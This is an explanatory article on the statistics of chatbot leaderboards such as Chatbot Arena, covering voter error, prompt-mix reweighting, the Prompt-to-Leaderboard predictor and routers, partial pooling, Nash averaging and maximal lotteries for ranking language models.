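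Those figures are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than the other model, so two people who usually picked it would often agree even if neither had read the answers. The last column of the table shows how often they would agree by chance, given how often each judge chose GPT-4 Turbo and ignoring ties.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
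|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and first expert | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and second expert | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and first expert | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and second expert | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

Each matchup had at most 160 battles, so each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points or more. In some rows, the voters and experts may therefore have agreed no more often than they would by chance. Both groups clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo overall, but the test is weak evidence that individual votes were right.

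The experts gave it 87% to 89% of the battles against Llama 2 13B, a lead of about 330 to 370 rating points, while the voters gave it 81%, a lead of about 250 points. LMSYS attributes most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Such mistakes shrink the measured differences between models but don't necessarily change their order.

A voter who disagrees with the experts isn't always wrong. According to LMSYS, the experts disagreed with each other mostly about prompts without a single right answer. On those prompts, the person who asked may well be the better judge, but a test that uses experts as the standard can't detect that.

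Math provides a clearer standard. In roughly 490 battles where only one answer was right, Jung and colleagues found that voters picked it 74% of the time. The other 26% includes ties as well as wrong choices. The mistakes often involved complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

This result is understandable, because people often ask questions when they don't know the answers. They know best what they wanted, but may be unable to tell whether they got it. A homeowner, for example, can judge whether an explanation of a tax rule is clear but may not notice that the rule is out of date.

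Errors like these reduce the influence of correctness on a ranking. Suppose only A is right on 20% of prompts, only B is right on 10%, and each wins half of the remaining battles. If voters always recognized the right answer, A would win 55% of all battles and lead by 35 Elo points. If they chose the right answer 74% of the time, A would win 52.4% and lead by 17. Length, tone and formatting would then have relatively more influence.

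People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If people agree with themselves only this often, an expert who agrees with a voter 75% of the time may be doing about as well as anyone could.

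No study cited here measures how much an outsider misses about what a chatbot user wanted, but *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) offers a distant analogy. It compared outsiders' labels of the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Readers demographically similar to the writer typically found 60% of the emotions, and other readers found 56%. Matching judges to askers by age or background may therefore recover only a little of what the asker knows.

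### What assigned questions would gain and lose

Assigned questions let an organizer match the target mix exactly and include important topics that volunteers rarely raise, such as drug doses. The organizer can also give the same questions to models tested months apart. This would remove the changes in question mix over time that can reverse a ranking on Arena.

Several people can also judge the same answers, which makes careless voting easier to detect. On Arena, hardly any two people judge the same pair of answers, so a random vote is hard to tell from an honest one. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking.

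Repeated judgments help less on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students rate answers to assigned questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across pairs of models and criteria. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement. None of them had asked the question, so they had no particular use for the answer.

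Using a small set of questions also has a statistical cost. Suppose 20 people judge two models' answers to each of 500 questions, for 10,000 votes in total. If A's chance of winning averages 50% but varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of its average win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{500} + \frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

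The first term comes from which 500 questions happen to be in the set, and the second from disagreement among the people judging each one (0.16 is the variance that remains within a question). With 10,000 different questions and one vote on each, the standard error would be 0.5 points. The 10,000 votes on repeated questions are therefore only as precise as about 1,300 votes on separate questions, and adding judges would barely reduce the error. Drawing a new question for each vote from a large collection with the target mix would be better, and would also limit leaks into training data.

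Letting people choose their own prompts also helps Arena collect votes without paying for them. LMSYS left the text box empty partly because free answers to their own questions give people a reason to take part. Few volunteers would read two answers to a stranger's question about database queries, so an organizer who assigned such questions would have to pay evaluators. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost £22,500 before fees if each took one of its 15-minute sessions. Expert comparisons that take an hour each would cost far more.

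A direct test would randomly assign people either to choose their own questions or to judge assigned ones, with the same models and mix of topics. None of the studies described here did this. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) made the nearest comparison in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, where they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first.

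| Source | Questions | Votes | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Chosen by voters | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| MT-bench | 80 fixed questions, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. They also found that stability depends on the gap between the models' scores. If the top two models on Arena are almost tied, removing two votes can swap them even if the questions are good. A stable ranking on 80 questions can also be wrong for a company whose questions are different.

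## Predicting results for each prompt and averaging them

Reweighting and quotas need votes from every domain in the target mix, and votes in a narrow domain build up slowly. Questions about SQL, the language for querying databases, make up about 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would need between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total to publish a stable SQL ranking.

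Arena now has that many. If SQL's share has held, the 9.2 million votes behind the text leaderboard include about 55,000 on SQL, or 260 battles for each of the 427 models. A win rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But even this many votes can be too few for narrower uses. If 2% of SQL questions are in Turkish, a company with Turkish database engineers would have about 1,100 relevant votes, or five battles per model.

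The alternative is to predict the missing votes. Arena has many votes on SQL in English and some on other subjects in Turkish, and both contain information about SQL in Turkish. A program trained on all the votes can estimate which model would win on any prompt, and averaging its estimates over a company's prompts ranks the models for that company.

### A score for every model on every prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, or P2L. They trained a language model that takes only a prompt as input, without any answers, and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models. It might score model A 80 points above model B for a question about SQL, but 40 points below it for a birthday poem.

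An ordinary language model ends in a layer that scores every possible next word. Frick and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a number for each ranked model, then trained the network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Their predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small for language models. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(H_t, p_t), \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(s_{m'}(z_t)-s_m(z_t)\big)}$$

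where $z_t$ is the prompt in battle $t$, and $s_m(z)$ is the score of model $m$ on prompt $z$. The vote $H_t$ and the loss $\ell$ are the same as for the overall leaderboard. The only change is that the scores now depend on the prompt.

The predictor can learn probabilities even though almost every prompt has just one vote. Suppose A wins 60% of battles on a certain kind of prompt. Predicting 60% every time gives an average loss of 0.67, while predicting 90% gives 0.98, because the loss is then much higher on the 40% of battles that A doesn't win. Training therefore pushes the predictions toward the true win rate for similar prompts.

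The simple version has no separate outcome for a tie. Counting a tie as half a win for each model hides the difference between prompts on which voters often see no difference and prompts that split them evenly. Frick and colleagues therefore also used the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry from the 1960s. With $\pi_m = e^{s_m}$ as a model's strength,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\gamma\,\pi_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B+\gamma\,\pi_A}$$

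and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When $\gamma = 1$ there are no ties. When $\gamma = 1.5$ and the models are equally strong, each wins 40% of battles and 20% are ties.

Another version treats "both bad" as a separate outcome. It adds 1 to each denominator and gives "both bad" a probability of $1/(1+\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Voters reject both answers a third of the time if both models have a strength of 1 on a prompt, and about 5% of the time if both have a strength of 9. The absolute level of the scores, which is arbitrary on Arena's leaderboard, becomes meaningful here because low scores for every model mark a prompt that they all handle badly.

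### Ranking models for any mix of prompts

Suppose a company draws 200 prompts at random from its logs. P2L predicts a win rate for every pair of models on each prompt. The company averages each pair's win rate over the 200 prompts to get $\bar\theta_{jk}$, then fits one set of scores to these averages:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{j<k} \ell\big(\bar\theta_{jk},\, p_{jk}(s)\big)$$

Here $p_{jk}(s)$ is the win rate that the scores imply for model $j$ over model $k$. The company doesn't have to define domains, estimate their shares or calculate weights, because its sample of prompts already has the target mix.

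The formula gives all pairs of models equal weight, which affects the result whenever no set of scores can match every win rate. In the earlier example, A led B by 100 points and B led C by 100, but A beat C only 65% of the time, which corresponds to 108 points. The fitted gap between A and C is about 108 points if nearly all the weight goes to that pair, and about 200 if hardly any does. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that changing how an arena chooses pairs can likewise change its ranking, even with unlimited votes from people whose preferences stay the same. It therefore defines its target as the best-fitting scores for a fixed mix of prompts, with every pair weighted equally.

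A shortcut would be to average each model's scores over the prompts and skip the win rates, but this gives a different result, as it did for Python games and films. Imagine a mix with only two prompts:

| Prompt | Share of the mix | A's win rate over B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a database query | 20% | 95% | +512 |
| Explain an error message | 80% | 38% | −85 |
| **Average** | | **49.4%** | **+34** |

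Averaging win rates and averaging scores put different models first. A loses slightly more often than it wins on average, but its average score is 34 points higher, which would imply a win rate of 55%.

Averaging scores and averaging win rates give different results because scores have no upper limit and win rates do. If A's win rate on the database query rose from 95% to 99%, A would win four more battles in a hundred on that prompt, but its lead there would grow by 287 points and its average lead by 57. Averaging scores therefore gives lopsided prompts a lot of influence. It also makes the ranking depend on whether the predictor distinguishes 95% from 99%, which is hard to learn from single votes. Averaging win rates avoids both problems.

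The choice of average also matters with real votes. Frauen and colleagues applied both kinds of average to 20 models from Arena. Their Bradley-Terry measure, which averages scores over prompts, moved models further from their places in an earlier published ranking than the average win rate did. This shows that the same data can yield different orders, but not which average is more accurate, because the earlier ranking wasn't known to be correct.

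### Four tests of P2L

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on Arena votes that they had kept out of training. It predicted the outcomes better than the overall leaderboard did, and its predictions improved steadily with larger predictors and more votes.

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" also tests whether P2L can reproduce Arena's rankings for separate categories of prompts. Given only 100 to 250 prompts from a category, P2L produced rankings close to those from actual votes.

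Such a small number of prompts is enough because each one yields a predicted probability for all 8,385 pairs of the 130 models, while a vote yields one outcome for one pair. If model A's win rate over model B varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, averaging predictions over 250 prompts gives a standard error of 0.9 points from the choice of prompts. Even 250 votes on that one pair would give a standard error of 3.2 points. The 0.9 points don't include errors in the predictions.

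The other two tests used P2L as a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result. In January 2025 the router was added to Arena as a separate entry and ranked first, 25 points above the best single model. With that lead, it should win 53.6% of battles against that model. A router can beat all the models it draws on only if different models are best on different prompts, so this result is good evidence that the models' relative strengths vary within Arena's mix of prompts.

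Frick and colleagues also ran the router on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions whose answers can be checked automatically. It did about as well there as the best single model available to it.

| Test | Evidence about a new prompt mix |
|---|---|
| Held-out Arena votes | None, since these prompts have the same mix as the training data |
| Arena's categories | Some, since the mix changes, but the training data included votes from every category |
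| Router on Arena | None, since the site and its voters are the same |
| Router on LiveBench | Some, since the questions come from elsewhere, but the test measures correct answers rather than preferences |

The category test is the most relevant to a company whose prompts resemble some part of Arena's. LiveBench is less similar to Arena, but a router can do well there by mostly choosing one strong model, even if it ranks the others incorrectly. A hospital or law firm would want to see a predicted ranking compared with votes from a different group of people on their own prompts, and neither test does this.

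### An independent comparison

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods, including P2L's, on five benchmarks that record which models answered each question correctly. They retrained every method on these records rather than on human votes.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zooter (the best of the 21) | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 77.0% |
| P2L | 76.5% |

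P2L did slightly worse than a simple nearest-neighbor method, which finds the most similar questions in the training data and picks the model that did best on them. On every benchmark, even the best router scored 11 to 29 percentage points below an ideal router, which picks a model with a right answer whenever one exists.

This comparison was a little unfair to P2L, because all the methods worked from fixed embeddings of the questions, while Frick and colleagues had trained the whole language model. Lu and colleagues therefore trained eight of the methods, including P2L, in full on 300,000 questions. The eight methods' average accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 69.4% on that benchmark. Nearest neighbors with the same additional data and a larger encoder also reached 69.4%.

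Luck explains little of the gap between actual routers and the ideal one. A weak model sometimes gets a hard question right by luck, so no router could fully close the gap. But when Lu and colleagues asked each model ten times and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained.

Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. The routers favored the same top models on hard questions as on all the others, even though correct answers to the hard questions were spread much more evenly across models. On the nine-model benchmark, hard questions were 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap.

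A router has to pick the right model for each question, but a leaderboard only needs the average over many questions to be right, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. They won't cancel out if the predictor systematically pulls its estimates toward models' general strength. In the worked example, model A's win rate against model B is 51.9% on Arena's mix and 47.0% on everyday use. If the predictor captures only half of each domain's departure from A's overall win rate, its estimate for everyday use will lie halfway between those two figures. Half of the bias will then remain, even with a larger sample of everyday prompts.

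The experiment doesn't show how strong this pull is for P2L on human votes. Preferences may be easier to predict than correctness because they also depend on tone and length, and models probably differ more consistently in those.

### What the predictions leave uncorrected

P2L can change the mix of prompts but not the people who judged the answers. Given a hospital's questions, it predicts what Arena users who ask such questions would prefer. The wording of a prompt can hint at who wrote it, so the predictions may capture some of the difference between what surgeons and patients prefer. But two people can type the same request for code and want different answers, and P2L would make the same prediction for both.

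Rare prompts are a second problem. If almost nobody on Arena asked about drug doses, P2L would still extrapolate a single number for each dosing question from whatever prompts looked most similar, and the average would look as precise as any other. Checking how close a company's prompts are to Arena's in embedding space is as necessary here as it is before reweighting.

The predictions also lack error bars. Recalculating the average on different samples of prompts accounts only for the variation between prompts, not for errors in the predictions. The doubly robust correction described earlier can fix this where there are votes on similar prompts.

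That correction makes it safe to add other predictions. Frauen and colleagues give the predictor an AI judge's verdict as an extra input, which reduces the error if the judge is good. If the judge is bad, the predictor can learn to ignore it. They also derive a rule for choosing which prompts and pairs to show human voters, favoring those on which people disagree most and those that affect the ranking most. In simulations with the same budget, the rule gave errors 4% to 15% lower than random choice did, but these differences were within the margin of error.

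A simpler predictor makes uncertainty easier to calculate. Avelar Menendez and colleagues represented each prompt by ten labels instead of its full text. For ten models, their predictor has 99 free parameters, few enough for standard statistical theory to give valid ranges of ranks. The ranges are wider for kinds of prompts with few votes, so readers can see where the rankings rely on extrapolation. However, two prompts with the same labels always get the same ranking, even if one is about SQL and the other about video games.

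### Pooling votes across domains

Partial pooling is an older statistical remedy for domains with few votes. It averages a domain's own result with the overall result, giving the former more weight when the domain has more votes. HUMAINE's analysis used partial pooling for groups of people, and it also works for kinds of prompts.

Suppose A beats B 52% of the time overall and 70% of the time on SQL, and suppose A's true win rates in different domains typically differ from its overall rate by $\tau = 6$ percentage points. With $n$ SQL votes and a standard deviation of about 50 points for a single vote, the pooled estimate is

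$$52 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 50^2/n}\,(70-52)$$

| SQL votes | Margin for a separate estimate | Pooled estimate | Margin for the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 52.0% | ±12 points |
| 10 | ±31 points | 54.3% | ±11 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | 59.5% | ±9 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | 67.8% | ±4 points |
| 5,000 | ±1 point | 69.8% | ±1 point |

With ten votes, the pooled estimate stays close to 52%, because 70% could easily be luck. With 5,000 votes, it almost equals the SQL result. A domain with no votes still gets an estimate, with a wide margin of error that P2L would not provide. That margin is right only if the missing domain differs from the overall rate about as much as the other domains do.

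Pooling of this kind pulls SQL toward the average of all domains, although Python is surely a better guide to SQL than poetry is. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, let related domains share more. They assume that a few underlying skills determine all the scores, so that model $m$'s score on task $t$ is

$$s_{t,m} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_{t,k}\,b_{m,k}$$

where $b_{m,k}$ is the model's level of skill $k$ and $a_{t,k}$ is how much the task depends on it. If there were a single skill that helped on every task, all tasks would rank the models in the same order and only the gaps would differ. With two skills, the order can change.

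The saving comes from estimating fewer parameters. With ten tasks and thirty models, a separate ranking for each task requires 290 free scores, while using two skills for all tasks requires only 74 free parameters. Once votes on other tasks have established the models' skills, a new task adds two unknowns instead of 29.

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun tested the method on Arena votes for thirty leading models in ten categories. When votes were scarce, it identified the top models in each category much better than ranking each category separately did. It also classifies each model as certainly in the top group, certainly outside it, or undecided, and it left fewer models undecided than separate rankings did.

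The method would miss an ability that matters only in one domain, such as knowing a particular company's version of SQL, since no other domain contains evidence of it. Its guarantees also require that no task be much rarer than the average one. That is plausible for Arena's ten categories because they are broad, but less plausible for a domain with 0.6% of the prompts.

The main practical difference from P2L is that partial pooling requires someone to define the domains first. For a company whose prompts fit a few familiar categories, partial pooling is probably the safer choice, because its uncertainty is much easier to calculate. P2L is more useful when the prompts are too specific or too mixed for any list of categories, as long as the voting data includes similar prompts.

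Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a handful of rankings instead of one overall ranking or one per prompt. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. Coverage is an easy test to pass, because a vote needs to fit only one of the five rankings. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders, with wide gaps between models, would cover nearly every vote without helping to predict any of them. The five are useful only if readers know beforehand which one applies to them. Language is the most promising guide, given how much better separate rankings by language fitted the votes.

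### How Arena uses prediction now

Arena runs a router called Max, released in February 2026 and trained on more than 5 million votes. Its strongest version came first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500, and another version scored five points lower but responded much faster. Frick was one of the two researchers who presented Max in Arena's March update, but Arena didn't explain in its announcement whether Max predicts scores the same way P2L does.

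On prompts with images, Max sent 62% of battles to one OpenAI model. According to Arena, sending the other 38% elsewhere gained Max 12 points, and it finished 3 points above the best single model. A 3-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.4% against that model, so choosing a model for each prompt had only a small benefit on this leaderboard, though Max also sometimes gave up quality for speed.

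P2L can't rank a new model until that model has collected votes, because it learns the model's scores from them. Arena's AutoEval, launched in July 2026, can score a new model without human votes on it by judging its answers. AutoEval takes prompts and answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. A reward model, trained on Arena's votes to predict which answer people prefer, then compares the new answers with the old ones. Arena combines the reward model's choices with human votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way, in less than an hour.

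To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on votes through April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ordered them correctly over 90% of the time.

Arena can also choose the prompts, so AutoEval could rank models for a hospital using the hospital's own questions. AutoEval has an advantage over P2L on unfamiliar subjects because it reads the answers and can at least detect that one is clearer or more complete. But it was trained on Arena's votes, so it may repeat voters' mistakes and favor a clear answer with the wrong dose. The published correlation of 0.98 was measured on prompts from Arena's live traffic and doesn't show how well AutoEval would agree with doctors and nurses on a hospital's questions.

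## Which mix of questions a ranking should represent

Reweighting, quotas and prediction can all move a ranking toward a target mix, but somebody still has to choose the target.

### Five candidate targets

The most obvious choice is for a ranking to represent actual use, counting every question people ask once. Such a ranking predicts how often a typical user would prefer one model's answer to another's, and the usage studies described earlier can supply the share of each kind of question. But current use partly reflects what current models do well. If people have stopped asking chatbots about tax law because the answers were poor, a model that gets tax law right will gain little in the ranking.

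Equal weight for every domain keeps a popular subject from drowning out the rest, and it needs no usage data.

A ranking can also weight questions by the economic value of a good answer or the harm a bad one could do. GDPval does something like this when it selects occupations by total pay. Pay is easy to look up, but a target based on it would leave out questions asked outside paid work, such as a parent's question about a child's fever.

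For a company buying a model, its own prompts are the best target, though the result may be of little use to anyone else.

The last candidate protects against the worst case by judging each model on the domain or group where it does worst. This might suit a public service, because a chatbot that works very well in English doesn't help people who need to use it in Polish.

These targets treat a rare but important domain very differently. Return to models A and B, and suppose that medical questions make up 2% of everyday use, taken from the 60% for information. A wins 70% of battles on medical questions, and its other win rates are still 62% on coding, 46% on information and 44% on writing. (All these numbers are invented.)

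| Target | Weight of medical questions | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 2% | 47.5% |
| Equal weight for the four domains | 25% | 55.5% |
| Stakes, if a medical question counts 50 times as much as any other | 51% | 58.6% |
| A hospital's prompts (80% medical, 20% writing) | 80% | 64.8% |
| Worst domain | 0% for A, 100% for B | 44%, against 30% for B |

B ranks first when the target is actual use, and A ranks first under every other target. The last row scores each model by its worst domain, which is writing for A and medicine for B, so medical questions determine B's score but don't affect A's.

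The factor of 50 is a guess, but A leads whenever a medical question counts more than about seven times as much as any other.

### Equal weight depends on where the lines are drawn

Weighting domains equally gives a lot of power to whoever defines them, because dividing the domains differently can change the ranking even when the prompts and votes stay the same. With coding, information and writing at a third each, A wins 50.7% of battles. If we split coding into web pages, databases and scripts, and suppose A wins 62% in each, coding's share of the total rises from 33% to 60% and A's win rate rises to 55.2%. If we split information into three instead, A's win rate falls to 48.8% and B takes the lead.

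The categories that Jung and colleagues built from Arena's prompts have the same problem. Three of the eight broad categories cover software development, infrastructure, and data and AI. These subjects make up about 30% of the prompts, but weighting the categories equally would raise their share to 37.5%. Equal weighting would therefore increase the influence of programmers, even though one might adopt it to reduce that influence.

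Medicine has no broad category of its own. Two of the 53 mid-level categories cover it (health and wellness, and medical and clinical analysis), so weighting all 53 equally would give medicine 3.8% of the total. But medicine is also one of the eight occupational fields with their own Arena leaderboards, and averaging those equally would give it 12.5%.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method that duplicated tasks can't distort. They illustrate the problem with three AI agents, here called X, Y and Z, and a benchmark to which someone adds a slight variant of an existing task:

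| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average without variant | Average with variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | **86.0** | 83.8 |
| Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | **87.5** |

The variant reverses the whole ranking, although it tests almost nothing new.

Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks agents to maximize the score and the other picks tasks to minimize it. Each player assigns probabilities to their options. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. Each agent's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by the task player's equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

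For the scores in the table, the task player puts about 70% of its weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. X and Z tie at 85.06, just ahead of Y at 85.00. Adding the variant changes none of these numbers, because the task player puts no weight on it. An exact copy of task 3 would share the 30% with the original.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Plain averages had put the best agents ahead of humans, but under this method humans tied for first. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the agents of the time.

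The main objection is that the tasks' weights come from the game rather than from the person who needs the ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, point out that Nash averaging may base its ratings on just a few tasks and leave out a large amount of other data. In the small example, task 2 gets no weight, although X beats Z on it by 19 points. X and Z have equal Nash averages, which would mislead a reader who mainly needs task 2.

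Nash averaging, like Arena's removal of duplicates, can hide real demand. It counts a question once, whether one person sent it a thousand times or a thousand people need the answer. Lanctot and colleagues add that the ratings can be very sensitive to which agents are included. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user.

### Extending the game to prompts and pairs of models

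An arena compares two models on each prompt, so the game needs three players. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one player picks a prompt and the other two each pick a model. The prompt player scores points when one model's answer is clearly better than the other's. Prompts that separate the leading models therefore get the most weight, and prompts they all answer equally well get little.

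A game with three players can have many equilibria, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and different equilibria can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues developed a rule that selects one equilibrium and is unaffected by exact copies. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another solution, which gives the same ratings whichever of the remaining equilibria one uses.

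Liu and colleagues tested their equilibrium ranking on 17 models and the 500 prompts of an early version of Arena-Hard-Auto, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The result was initially similar to the Elo ranking, with a few models a place or two apart. They then added extra copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The test shows that the method is robust to duplicated prompts, but Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality because it was judging its own answers.

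In a simulation, developers kept releasing new models to climb a leaderboard. Under Elo, the models improved mostly at whichever skill the initial prompts overrepresented, while under the equilibrium ratings they improved more evenly. This supports the equilibrium method regardless of any reader's needs, because an unbalanced leaderboard may also influence which models get built. However, the simulated developers cared only about the ranking, and skills were assumed to be independent of one another.

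These methods are better suited to stopping manipulation than to deciding which mix of questions a ranking should represent. Marris and colleagues note that anyone could raise a model's score on Arena by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well. A method that ignores copies prevents this. But a medical question on which the best models agree would have almost no influence on the equilibrium ranking, however many patients ask it.

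### Maximal lotteries

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to use voting theory. They treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents, and the person running the evaluation decides how much each voter counts. They recommend the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing a model at random, such that no opponent beats the chosen model more than half the time on average. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of votes that preferred model $i$ to model $j$, the margin between them is

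$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}-w_{ji}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}$$

A win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.2. The probabilities $p_i$ have to satisfy $\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0$ for every opponent $j$.

If one model beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If preferences go in a circle, the lottery can split the probability among several models. Suppose P beats Q 60% of the time, Q beats R 55% of the time, and R beats P 70% of the time. The maximal lottery then gives P 14%, Q 57% and R 29%. Against P, this mixture wins 0.57 × 40% + 0.29 × 70% + 0.14 × 50% = 50% of battles, and it also breaks even against Q and R. A Bradley-Terry ranking must put one of the three first, although each of them loses to another.

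The models with positive probability make a sensible shortlist, though few companies would want to pick a model at random. Lanctot and colleagues also turn the lottery into a full ranking by removing the shortlisted models, computing a new lottery for the rest, and repeating.

Adding a copy of a model to the list only splits that model's probability. But the margins still come from votes on some mix of prompts, and the lottery can be even more sensitive to that mix than a ranking is. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two languages. In English, Model 1 beats Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 beats Model 3, all with 80% of the votes. In Spanish, the results are the same except that Model 3 beats Model 1. If 51% of the weight is on English, Model 1 has a probability of 100%. At 49%, Models 1 and 3 have equal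 probabilities, each below 50%.

### Robust lotteries and groups that disagree

Khalaf and colleagues therefore look for a lottery that does well under many mixes. They start from the observed shares of each group and imagine an opponent who may move a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight from some groups to others. The robust lottery is

$$p^{\ast} = \arg\max_p \; \min_{w} \; \min_j \; \sum_i p_i\,M_{ij}(w)$$

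where $w$ is any mix of groups that the opponent can reach and $M(w)$ contains the average margins under that mix. When $\rho = 0$, this is the ordinary lottery on the pooled votes. When $\rho = 1$, the opponent can put all the weight on any one group.

In the example with two languages, Model 1 alone wins only 20% of Spanish battles against Model 3. The robust lottery for $\rho = 1$, which picks Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third, wins at least 40% of battles in either language against any opponent. However, the lottery is worse for English speakers than Model 1 alone, which was their best choice.

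Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models from spring and summer 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones, as measured on votes set aside for testing.

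They found a similar trade-off in HUMAINE's data on 15 models, with participants grouped by ethnicity. But the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models, so some of the differences between groups could be noise.

Noise is also a problem in their list of the Arena pairs on which languages disagreed most. In four of the five pairs, English voters preferred one model and Polish, Russian and Chinese voters all preferred the other. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, only English voters preferred Opus, but the comparison is based on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. If two models were equally good in every language, English voters would disagree with all three other groups one time in eight by chance. A list of the largest disagreements among 253 pairs would therefore probably include some that are due to chance.

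The improvement on the test votes is better evidence that languages really differ. So is Moondra and colleagues' finding that separate rankings by language fit Arena's votes much better.

Protecting the worst-served group is most useful when nobody can tell in advance which group a user belongs to. Language is usually obvious from the prompt, so a company could send Polish prompts to the best model for Polish and do the same for other languages. This would serve each group at least as well as a lottery.

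The method also requires a choice of domains. If the groups are coding, information and writing, it doesn't protect medical questions. If medicine is a separate group with ten votes, those votes may decide the result.

### Letting readers set the weights

Jung and colleagues let users choose the mix of questions. They built an interactive leaderboard in which users pick categories from a tree, exclude subcategories they don't need, and give double weight to the ones that matter most. The ranking updates with each choice. Users can also open a category to read its prompts and see how each model did on them.

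Ten practitioners tried it in 45-minute interviews. They included AI engineers, a security consultant, a credit data analyst and a university lecturer. Each had to choose one of ten models for a specific use, such as a tutoring chatbot.

Several participants found that a category's name didn't accurately describe its contents. One said a broad category had looked relevant until they opened it and found subcategories unrelated to their work. Another, who was choosing a model for math education, kept the high-school and early undergraduate topics and left out the advanced ones. Some also noticed when there were too few votes. One dismissed a 100% win rate for Kimi, a Chinese model, because the sample was too small, and another added related categories to get more data.

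These are sensible uses of a leaderboard, but the study can't show whether people chose better models. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and nobody tested the chosen models on the participants' own work.

One objection to freely chosen weights is that a vendor could pick a mix that flatters its own model. In the three-domain example, A's vendor could put all the weight on coding and advertise a 62% win rate, while B's vendor could put it all on writing and advertise 56%. With dozens of categories, vendors have many more ways to come first. For example, MiniMax could have advertised minimax-m1 as Arena's best model for math when it was 19th overall.

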